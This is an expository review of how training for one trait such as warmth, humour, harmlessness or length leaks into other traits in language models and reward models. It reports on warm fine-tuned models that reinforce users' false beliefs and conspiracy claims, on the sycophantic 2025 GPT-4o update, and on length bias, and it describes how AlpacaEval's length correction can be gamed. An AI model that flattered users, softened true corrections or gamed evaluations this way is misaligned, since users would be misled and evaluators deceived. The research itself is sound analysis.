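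Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training on both objectives causes interference. On average, the mixed model loses about ten points on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. But a reward model also has to tell when to refuse, and the mixed model does this better. It averages 75% across the two XSTest rows, against 51% and 52% for the specialists, which got their high scores by nearly always preferring an answer or nearly always preferring a refusal.

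The paper also reports how much of the specialists' behaviour the mixed model kept, measured as the share of items the mixed model got right among those at least one specialist got right. This share averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. These figures are weaker evidence of interference than they seem. Where the specialists disagree on almost every item, one of them is almost always right, so the share is close to the mixed model's accuracy. On the dangerous requests, the share was 0.43 and the accuracy was 42%.

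For each specialist model, they also identified the 10% of neurons most active on its own kind of data. Switching these off in the harmless model lowered its scores on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly raised its scores on helpfulness tests. Switching them off in the helpful model lowered helpfulness by 7 points and raised harmlessness by about 5. The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random in the same layers. In the mixed model, switching off the shared neurons lowered harmlessness by 10 points and helpfulness by 4.4, while switching off the neurons unique to one objective lowered scores by about a point or less.

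Shared neurons could hold something that both objectives need. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model and measured whether the two transplants moved its accuracy in the same direction. A score of +1 means they always did, and −1 means they always moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the score was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, it was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, which is close to no effect. The shared neurons therefore seem to carry opposed signals about when to refuse, though the harmlessness result rests on eight tests. All the models are small, and no language model was trained on the reward model's scores.

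Even when the mixed model preferred the right reply, its scores were closer to zero than the specialists'. A reward with smaller gaps between replies moves a language model less at the same β, according to the covariance formula. Replacing a specialist reward with a mixed one while keeping other settings the same would therefore weaken the steering as well as change the balance of attributes.

### What more humour does to the other two

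The "Helpful Assistant" task adds humour to this pair. Yang and colleagues and several later groups use it to test methods that balance rewards. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, and three public reward models score the replies. According to *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025), the helpful and harmless models were trained on HH-RLHF and pick the preferred reply nearly 80% of the time. The humour model was trained on a dataset of jokes and detects them with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed jokes and false alarms) of 0.95. It therefore measures whether a reply looks like a joke, not whether the joke suits the question.

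The usual way of plotting the results makes the effect of humour hard to see. Yang and colleagues shift weight between humour and helpfulness and plot the average scores on both. If humour has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, raising w changes the average helpfulness reward at the rate

(Cov(humour, helpfulness) − Var(helpfulness)) / β

The first term is leakage from humour. The second arises because the weight on helpfulness has decreased. If the two rewards have equal variance, their covariance can't exceed that variance, so the curve can't slope upward, even if their correlation is 0.9. A falling curve therefore doesn't show that humour harms helpfulness. To isolate the leakage, one would have to raise the weight on humour while holding the weight on helpfulness fixed.

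Some of the measured loss also comes from the method. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) reports that its method achieved a better set of harmlessness–humour combinations than Yang and colleagues' method in every comparison on that pair. When one method beats another on both rewards, the weaker method's losses weren't forced by the rewards.

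Data from Open Assistant, a dataset rated by volunteers, give a rough idea of the leakage into helpfulness. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between its ratings for humour and overall quality. If that held among replies to the same prompt, raising humour by one standard deviation would lower quality by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small. The helpful reward model's scores might fall more than the volunteers' ratings, because jokes are short and *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2024) found that the model's scores tend to rise with length.

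The evidence on harmlessness is mixed. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) had models complete jokes and counted the harmful ones. OLMo-2-13B produced stereotypes in 61% of its completions and toxic content in 48%. Asking it to finish the joke without being offensive lowered these rates to 52% and 46%. The same instruction reduced a Mistral model's stereotypes more, from 61% to 44%, but barely changed its toxic content (27% to 26%). When a model's funny replies are this often harmful, a reward for humour alone could easily favour harmful ones. However, completing jokes is very different from answering the ordinary questions an assistant gets, and these rates cover only jokes, with no comparison to the same models' unfunny replies.

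*HumorReject* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests with a joke. On 100 such requests, humorous replies rose from 0 to 95% and safe replies from 97% to 100%. The training data paired humour with harmless answers, so the model could become much funnier on these prompts without becoming less safe. Outright refusals fell from 96% to 2%. This was the purpose of the training, but it would be severe leakage for a developer who wanted a funnier model that still refused harmful requests.

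## Response length as a shared confound

Many of the correlations that cause leakage arise from response length. Raters and reward models often score longer answers higher on helpfulness, expertise and detail, so training for one of these tends to lengthen replies and raise the other scores too.

Length is unusually easy to change, because a model can write more without any new information and one sentence in the prompt is enough to make it do so. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had a GPT-4 Turbo judge compare GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary replies with replies it wrote when asked to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise replies won 22.9% of their comparisons with the ordinary ones, and the detailed replies won 64.3%.

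Reward models also easily become sensitive to length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared long and short versions of the same correct answers to find a length direction in a reward model's activations, much as researchers build a steering vector. Removing this direction changed how the model scored length. The same approach worked much less well on reward models' tendency to favour answers that agree with the user.

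Length is also associated with how personal a reply seems. In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two replies better suited a described user. On questions written for that user, a reward model's verbosity score alone matched people's choice in 84% of the easy pairs, compared with 78% for its helpfulness score. In the hard pairs, where both replies were tailored to some degree, the verbosity score matched only 61% of the time. Many of the easy pairs compared a generic reply with a tailored one, and tailoring may take more words.

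### Three causal roles

Length can play three roles in these links:

- Carrier of quality: more words → more of the question answered → a higher score.
- Bias in the rater: more words → a higher score, with nothing more answered.
- Common cause: a higher expertise score ← more words → a higher empathy score.

A judge can score longer responses higher both because the extra words are useful and because it is biased toward long text. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that longer responses win more comparisons because they generally contain more information, though not necessarily better information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes features such as length as partly informative about quality and correlated with one another. Whenever length raises two scores, it is a common cause of both, whether or not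 the extra words help the reader.

Suppose a model gives eight replies to the same question, four short and four long, and a judge scores each from 1 to 5.

| Short replies: expertise | Short replies: empathy | Long replies: expertise | Long replies: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Over all eight replies, expertise and empathy correlate at 0.5, but the correlation is zero among the short replies and among the long ones. A small push towards expertise would still raise empathy by half a point for every point of expertise, because training would make long replies more common. If the developer held length constant, empathy wouldn't change.

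When length is the only link between two scores and the relationships are linear, the correlation between the scores equals the product of their correlations with length. Each score here correlates with length at 0.71, so length alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between them.

Comparing only replies of equal length can hide a real improvement. Suppose training turns a model that writes only the short replies into one that writes only the long ones. Its average rises from 2 to 4 on both attributes, but an evaluator who compares only replies of the same length will find no improvement. The evaluator is right if the judge gives long replies higher scores only because they are long. But if the user asked how to set up a router, and the short replies stop after the first step while the long ones give every step, the gain in expertise is real and the evaluator has missed it. The scores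 are identical in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by analyzing the scores alone. They have to intervene, for example by padding a reply without adding information, or by adding a missing step and cutting words elsewhere.

If a warm model writes shorter answers than a neutral one, part of any drop in its accuracy score could likewise come from what it left out.

Comparing replies of equal length can also create a correlation where there is none. Suppose a model's replies consist only of facts and kind remarks, each 20 words long, and the numbers of the two are unrelated. A 100-word reply has five items, so every extra fact means one fewer kind remark. Among replies of that length, the two are perfectly negatively correlated.

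### How much of early RLHF was length

Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF lengthens replies, but they mostly treated this as a quirk of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of RLHF's improvement came from longer replies in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three sets of preferences: WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions; Stack, where upvotes ranked technical answers; and RLCD, where a model wrote both the better and the worse reply as prompted.

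*A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF* sorts replies into 20-token buckets by length and measures how much the reward rose within each bucket. Dividing the average rise within buckets by the total rise gives the share of the gain that doesn't come from longer replies.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
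| After PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain within length buckets | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Same, with three times the KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The most striking figure, 2% for WebGPT, is also the least reliable, because training lengthened the replies so much that few fell in the same length buckets as those from before training. With the stronger KL penalty the lengths overlapped more, so 15% is a better guide. On Stack, the replies were already near the 256-token limit, so the model had little room to gain reward by writing more.

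The bucket method also attributes to length every change that comes with the extra words, useful or not. Two of the paper's sample replies show both kinds of change. Asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the model gave a short, wrong answer before PPO, paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and added a paragraph of explanation. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it gave a sensible sentence about muscle memory before PPO. After PPO, it wrote a long paragraph that ended by attributing this mostly to choice and comfort. The table can't show how common each kind of change was.

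DPO, which learns from the same comparisons, also lengthened replies on all three datasets, though less than PPO did.

For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. The reward was highest at a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and fell on either side. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting outputs about as often as those of ordinary PPO.

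The panel may have preferred longer replies, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight replies from the untrained model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training had evidently changed something else that the panel liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, replies grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

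*A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF* traces the increase in response length mainly to the reward models. Among eight replies to the same prompt, reward correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. In the preference data used to train these models, the longer reply won only 56%, 60% and 63% of the pairs. The reward models scored the two replies in most pairs almost equally. Where the scores differed clearly, they usually favoured the longer reply, even when it was the wrong choice. Balancing the data so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation barely changed.

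Their harmlessness reward model, by contrast, gave scores that correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with this reward alone didn't lengthen replies. Multiplying −0.3 by RLCD's 0.67 for helpfulness gives −0.2, so length by itself could make helpfulness and harmlessness look mildly opposed. This estimate is rough because the two correlations come from separate experiments. The opposition may also come from refusals rather than length itself, since a refusal is short, harmless and unhelpful.

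### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since tried to remove the effect of length on reward, and newer reward models favor long answers less. Some now give them lower scores. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B write a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then rewrite the correct one at greater length (477 words). The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. The last column gives the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models.

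| Reward model | Correct answer, normal length | Correct answer, lengthened | Reward–length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was much longer, which is close to a pure length bias. The four newer models did well at normal length but lost between 8 and 25 points when the correct answer was much longer. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them favouring verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Some of the drop may be justified, since padding a maths solution to nearly three times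 its length makes it worse, but a padded correct solution is still better than a wrong one.

The same four models gave higher rewards to longer replies on RewardBench 2. The two results are compatible because the benchmark mixes different kinds of requests, some of which need long replies.

Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt, which is the correlation that drives training. Across the five models, its absolute value averaged 0.10 on 512 general prompts with 64 replies each, and 0.076 on maths. Singhal and colleagues' earlier figures were 0.55 to 0.72. The two studies used different prompts, replies and models, so the ratio between their figures means little, but the drop is large enough that the preference for long answers has very probably shrunk.

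Other recent measurements also point to a modest preference for longer replies. *PIKA* (2025) had a reward model choose among five replies to each of 5,000 prompts. It chose the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the chosen replies were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted a reward model's training data to correct the model's biases. The method gave less weight to pairs in which the preferred reply was longer. Length was the most prominent surface feature in the weights, but its correlation with them was only −0.23, so it accounted for about 5% of their variation.

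The evidence is less clear for LLM judges. Song's 2026 survey still lists a preference for longer responses among their biases but doesn't give its size, and the 22.9% and 64.3% above come from an early-2024 judge. In Ong and colleagues' 2026 matrices, a model in which steering acts only through length explained at most 19% of the effects, so a judge's preference for length can't explain most of that leakage.

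### Length-controlled evaluation

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model. Developers could climb its leaderboard by making their models wordier. Dubois and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how often a model would win if its replies were as long as the baseline's. For each model they fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

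log-odds of winning = θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, Δ is how much longer its reply is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a very long reply gains little from further length. γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and φ and ψ measure how much length and difficulty matter for this model. The length-controlled win rate is the predicted chance of winning without the length term, averaged over all instructions.

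Suppose a model has θ = −0.5 and φ = 1, and its replies are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring difficulty, the log-odds of winning are −0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26, a win rate of about 57%. Without the length term, they are −0.5, a win rate of 38%.

The correction worked fairly well. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% under the concise and detailed instructions. An older GPT-4, which wrote about half as much as the baseline, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and gained 20 places in the ranking. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models (p = 0.07). This suggests that the judge had favored longer responses more than the voters did.

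But the regression removes the whole effect of length, including any part that comes from answering more of the question. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this, and list as a limitation their assumption that people want models compared as if their replies were equally long.

The estimate also depends on each model having written both short and long replies. If all of a model's replies are longer than the baseline's, the data don't show how it would do at equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. In one of the paper's experiments, training lengthened replies by an average of 1,883 characters, and it warns that the model's length-controlled win rate may be wrong.

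Someone who knows the formula can also exploit it. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except for good ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the bad results to shortness and raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

Asking a model for a different length can also change its length-controlled win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey word limits. When they scaled the limits in the prompts up and down without changing the model, its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. That range is about the same as the gap between Mixtral 8x7B (23.7%) and Mistral Medium (28.6%) on Dubois and colleagues' leaderboard.

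The paper treats the change in score with response length as proof that developers can still manipulate the score. Some of the change may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model that has to answer in fewer words leaves things out, and a fair judge should notice. Either way, a model's score differs at each length, and a single number doesn't show that.

To control for length, the paper adds a word limit to each test prompt, because a request such as "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages. A reply that exceeds the limit automatically loses. Each limit is the length of the shortest reply from three strong models. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time and won 29.2% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded it 10% of the time and won 38.5%.

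This score combines answer quality and compliance with the word limit. Among replies within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama about 43%, though the two models met the limit on different prompts. A study of leakage that uses word limits would do better to report quality and compliance separately.

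## When a change of style changes accuracy and safety

Tone looks easier to separate from content than length does, because extra words usually carry extra content. A chatbot can put "I'm glad you asked" in front of a correct date without changing the date. Developers often assume that a new tone changes only the wording of a reply, not its factual claims or the model's decision to answer or refuse. Factual questions are a good way to test this, because a judge only has to compare each reply with a known answer.

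### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and balanced them across factual questions, advice, creative writing, code, refusals and other requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies to sound like a close, supportive friend. They told it to express empathy, offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and use words like "we", while preserving every factual detail and adding little length.

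The researchers fine-tuned the five models on these rewritten conversations. To check that the models had become warmer, they used GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, to estimate how probable a reply's wording is after a phrase like "My friend said" and after one like "The stranger said". The warmth score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. Most of the increase in the score came in the first two passes through the training data, so they tested the models as they were after the second pass.

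Each model answered questions from four sets before and after the training. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, MedQA contains medical exam questions, and MASK Disinformation contains conspiracy theories and other false claims. The researchers used 500 questions from each of the first three sets and all 125 from the last. They reworded the medical questions to read as if a worried relative were asking ("My brother, a 15-year-old...").

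Error rates rose on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on Disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that accounts for differences between models and tasks. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so a few points could be a large relative change. Averaged over the tasks, errors became about 60% more common.

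Some of the errors were about well-known history. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small replied that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea. When asked which war without American participation had the most casualties, the warm GPT-4o named World War II and said in the next sentence that the United States played a significant role in it.

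GPT-4o also marked the replies. Two of the researchers checked 235 of its marks. One agreed with 90% of them and the other with 86%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 96%. A judge that is wrong on about one reply in ten could distort a seven-point difference, but only if it makes more mistakes on one style than on the other. Ibrahim and colleagues report agreement for all styles together, so we can't tell from their figures whether it did.

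### Sad users and mistaken users

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence of personal context to the same questions. In it, the user was sad, angry or happy; felt close to the model, deferred to it or treated it as a tool; or had a lot or very little at stake. Separately, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by saying they had told their friends that the capital of France was London.

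The table gives the number of percentage points of accuracy that each model lost through warmth training, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
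| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

Sadness changed the gap between warm and original models more than any other context. In the regression, the gap was 11.9 points when the user was sad, compared with 7.4 for plain questions. The table shows that the gap widened for only three of the five models and narrowed for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Deference narrowed the average gap to 5.2 points, and the other contexts made no significant difference.

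Ibrahim and colleagues report that when the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and they were about 40% more likely to reinforce the belief. Warmth training did make the models more sycophantic, but most of the 11 points is a general loss of accuracy, since the warm models were already less accurate when the user stated no false belief. On questions with no emotional or other context, a false belief lowered the original models' average accuracy by 4.9 points, from 81.4% to 76.5%, and the warm models' by 6.7 points, from 74.6% to 67.9%. Warmth therefore added less than two points of extra sycophancy on those questions. Over all contexts, the regression attributes 3.4 of the 11 points to the false belief.

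### Why the headline is larger than the average

The preprint's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the preprint's regression gives 7.4. The range seems to describe the worst combinations of model and context. Five models and nine contexts, each with a false belief present or absent, give 90 combinations, and the gap is at least 10 points in about a third of them. Nearly all of those come from Mistral-Small and Qwen. Only four gaps are above 20 points, all from Qwen, and the largest is the 27.5 in the table.

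*Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, in which warmth training "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy" (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026). Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in their own summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, describe warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate". The loss varied widely. Qwen's accuracy with sad and mistaken users fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, whereas GPT-4o lost 4 points on plain questions.

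### The controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style of the training text, and Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule these out.

They first tested general ability. Most scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The exception they mention is Llama 8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. GPT-4o also fell on MMLU, from 84.3% to 82.2%, and this was probably a small real loss because the confidence intervals don't overlap. Neither drop explains the main result. Llama 8B lost the most on MMLU and the least on plain factual questions, while Mistral-Small lost 15 points on the factual questions and nothing on MMLU. The models seem to have kept their knowledge, at least when they only had to pick a letter, which leaves little room for warmth.

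Refusal rates for harmful requests also stayed about the same, changing by no more than two points for any model on AdvBench. But refusals of ordinary questions changed more. The original Llama 70B declined to answer 633 of its 14,000 medical prompts, and the warm version declined 50. For Mistral-Small on TriviaQA, refusals rose from 14 to 147. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", so part of the change may be in the wording. They left refusals out of the accuracy scores (except on the disinformation questions, where a refusal counted as correct), so the warm Llama models were scored on some medical questions that the originals had declined and presumably found hard. These were less than 5% of the medical prompts, so they could account for only part of the loss of accuracy.

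Reply length seems to explain only a small part of the effect of warmth on errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and original replies 877, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters went with 0.32 points fewer errors. The 143-character difference would therefore account for about half a point. Similarly, including length in the regression reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Controlling for length doesn't quite hold the amount of information constant, because warm replies use some of their characters for kind remarks. However, the judge's instructions were to mark a reply wrong only if it gave the wrong answer or contradicted the right one, so a less complete reply shouldn't have counted as an error.

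The most informative control was to fine-tune Llama 70B and Qwen on a cold style. GPT-4o removed the empathy, reassurance and "we" from the warm replies, leaving direct, neutral text, and the training was otherwise identical. The researchers also instructed the original models, without fine-tuning, to be warm, using nearly the same wording they had given GPT-4o for the warm rewriting. The table shows the change in accuracy on questions with no emotional or other context.

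| Change made | Llama 70B, plain question | Llama 70B, false belief | Qwen 32B, plain question | Qwen 32B, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm fine-tuning | −4.8 | −4.5 | −9.7 | −13.2 |
| Cold fine-tuning | +7.1 | +5.9 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Instruction to be warm | +4.4 | +0.5 | −4.1 | −9.3 |

Cold training left Qwen's accuracy about the same and raised Llama's by 4 to 8 points in all 18 conditions, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't lower accuracy by itself. The colder style changed Llama's accuracy more than the warmer one did, although Ibrahim and colleagues describe the result as no change in reliability. The change was an improvement, but it still counts as leakage under the definition used here.

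The instruction to be warm lowered Qwen's accuracy in every condition but raised Llama's in 15 of 18. The three exceptions were conditions in which users held a false belief and were also angry, sad or under pressure. Ibrahim and colleagues describe these results as a similar but smaller and less consistent trade-off, and they report error increases of up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when a false belief was present. Averaged over the four tasks, though, Llama answered plain questions more accurately with the instruction than without it. The instructed Llama may also have been less warm than the fine-tuned version, which would make the comparison uneven.

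The experiments lack a control model trained on the original ShareGPT replies. Such a model would show how much of Llama's gain came from the cold style and how much from further training on these conversations.

### Why warmth might cost accuracy

The warm models could have lost accuracy because GPT-4o's rewrites changed the facts, but the cold models are evidence against this. GPT-4o wrote the cold replies from the warm ones, so any fact lost or garbled in the warm version would usually have carried over. The cold models should then have become less accurate too, but they didn't. Ibrahim and colleagues also compared 50 warm rewrites with the originals, but this is weaker evidence, because if one rewrite in 50 altered a fact, a sample of that size would miss the problem more than a third of the time.

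But a rewrite can keep every fact and still weaken a denial. When a user asked the warm Llama 8B whether Denver airport was secretly a headquarters with underground bunkers, it called the idea fascinating and speculative, said there had been "no official confirmation", and encouraged the user to keep exploring. A model trained on many softened replies could learn to contradict people less, and the cold rewriting, which asked for direct answers, would have reversed this. It is debatable whether such softening changes only the style, since a reply that no longer says the claim is false has lost some of its content, even if each sentence in it is defensible.

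Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a social explanation. People tell white lies and soften hard truths to protect relationships, so human-written text may link warmth with less honesty. Human raters may also reward warmth over accuracy. Fine-tuning for warmth would then also teach the model these habits. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If it is right, the loss of accuracy should be larger when the user seems vulnerable, and it was larger with sad users in three of the five models. The loss should also be larger when the user says they feel close to the model, but there the average gap was 6.9 points, no larger than for plain questions.

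Comfort and agreement may also be linked more directly, because agreeing with people is an easy way to please them. *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, in Scientific American, describes a study in *Science* in which participants preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of up to 0.87 between how agreeable a model's persona is and how sycophantic the model is, but in the paper's own tests, steering a model towards roles such as Peacekeeper didn't reliably make it more sycophantic. Such a link would explain the extra errors when users hold false beliefs, but not why a warm model gets more trivia questions wrong when the user has expressed no opinion. The section on independent control covers separating warmth from sycophancy in a model's activations.

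No single explanation covers all the results, and the differences between models suggest several causes. The effect sizes are also specific to these models, the newest of which dates from September 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues think their estimate is probably a lower bound, because their questions had clear answers and their training data were ordinary conversations. They also acknowledge that commercial developers may have better ways of balancing warmth with reliability, which would make the true loss of reliability smaller.

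### Edits meant to improve safety

In the warmth study, a change of style lowered accuracy. Conversely, an edit that targets accuracy or bias can change how the model treats its users. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested this with five methods for building and applying steering vectors on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

They targeted five scores, each with its own vectors. Two measured bias, through stereotyped answers and agreement with toxic statements about groups of people. Two measured hallucination, through claims that contradict a text the user supplied and claims with no support. The fifth measured refusal of harmful requests, which they lowered to test how robust it was. After each edit, they scored the model on everything else, including sycophancy, promoting particular brands, describing itself as human-like, prolonging conversations, reasoning,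 common misconceptions, moral judgement and political views.

They summarise each edit with two numbers, where y is a score between 0 and 1:

effectiveness = average over the target's datasets of (y_steered − y_unsteered) / (1 − y_unsteered)

entanglement = √( average over all other datasets of (y_steered − y_unsteered)² )

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, and entanglement is a typical size for the unintended changes. Because the unintended changes are squared, large ones count more, and rises and falls don't cancel out. Siu and colleagues also report the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, but it can make an edit look better than it is. For example, if an edit raises a target score from 0.96 to 0.98 and shifts every other score by 0.05, its effectiveness is 0.5 and its entanglement is 0.05. The ratio is 10, even though the unintended changes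 are larger than the intended one.

Reasoning barely changed under any edit, with average entanglement below 2 points. Social behaviours and normative judgement (the moral and political scores) changed most whatever the target, by more than 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. In the warmth study, too, maths and knowledge scores stayed nearly the same while the model's dealings with users got worse. A developer who checks only general benchmarks after an edit would probably miss these changes.

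The direction of the changes varied by model. Reducing hallucination on supplied texts made Gemma agree with more left-leaning statements and Llama with more right-leaning ones. Across all the hallucination edits, political shifts ranged from 28% left to 25% right of each model's starting point. Lowering the refusal score tended to make the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. It also severely worsened Llama's scores for explicit bias and commonsense morality, while Qwen's hardly changed. On Qwen, some edits reduced one kind of bias, stereotyped answers, but increased another, agreement with toxic statements.

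The method mattered as well. For reducing bias, one method's ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was 7.1 on Gemma and 8.4 on Qwen but 1.4 on Llama. For hallucination, another method's ratio was 1.8 on Llama and −0.8 on Gemma, where a negative ratio means that the target itself got worse. No method was best throughout, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another. Ong and colleagues' matrices for 67 behaviours also differed between models, though less erratically, perhaps because they averaged over many more prompts for each effect.

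All these figures apply to fairly gentle edits, because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, some edits became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying a vector only to prompts that resemble the target kind usually reduced the side effects without removing them. This worked badly for bias, because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that the vector was applied to both.

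Siu and colleagues suggest a cause but didn't test it. A model may store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different behaviours overlap, and steering along one also changes the others. This would explain why the side effects differ between models, since each model would arrange its concepts differently. But the hypothesis is compatible with almost any pattern of side effects, so the results provide little support for it.

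### Humour

Research on humour mostly concerns harmful content, and its results depend heavily on the setting. The models that completed jokes in *Engagement Undermines Safety* often produced stereotypes, while the model in *HumorReject* stayed safe when it joked in reply to harmful requests. This is probably because the first models had to finish jokes that someone had already set up, while the *HumorReject* model was trained on data in which the humour always came with a harmless answer.

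Neither result shows how a funnier tone affects factual accuracy. The nearest evidence is that Wang and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between humour and overall quality, which covers much more than accuracy. The warmth study would be easy to adapt to test this. GPT-4o could rewrite the same 3,667 replies to be funny, then remove the jokes to make a control set, and the four sets of questions would show whether accuracy fell. Reward training for humour, as in the "Helpful Assistant" task, might give a different result, because it favours whatever a joke detector scores highly and includes no instruction to keep the facts.

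### Tone in deployed chatbots

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began to release in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update, which was meant to improve the model's default personality, skewed towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that, as well as flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had decided by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable, changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the earlier version the next day.

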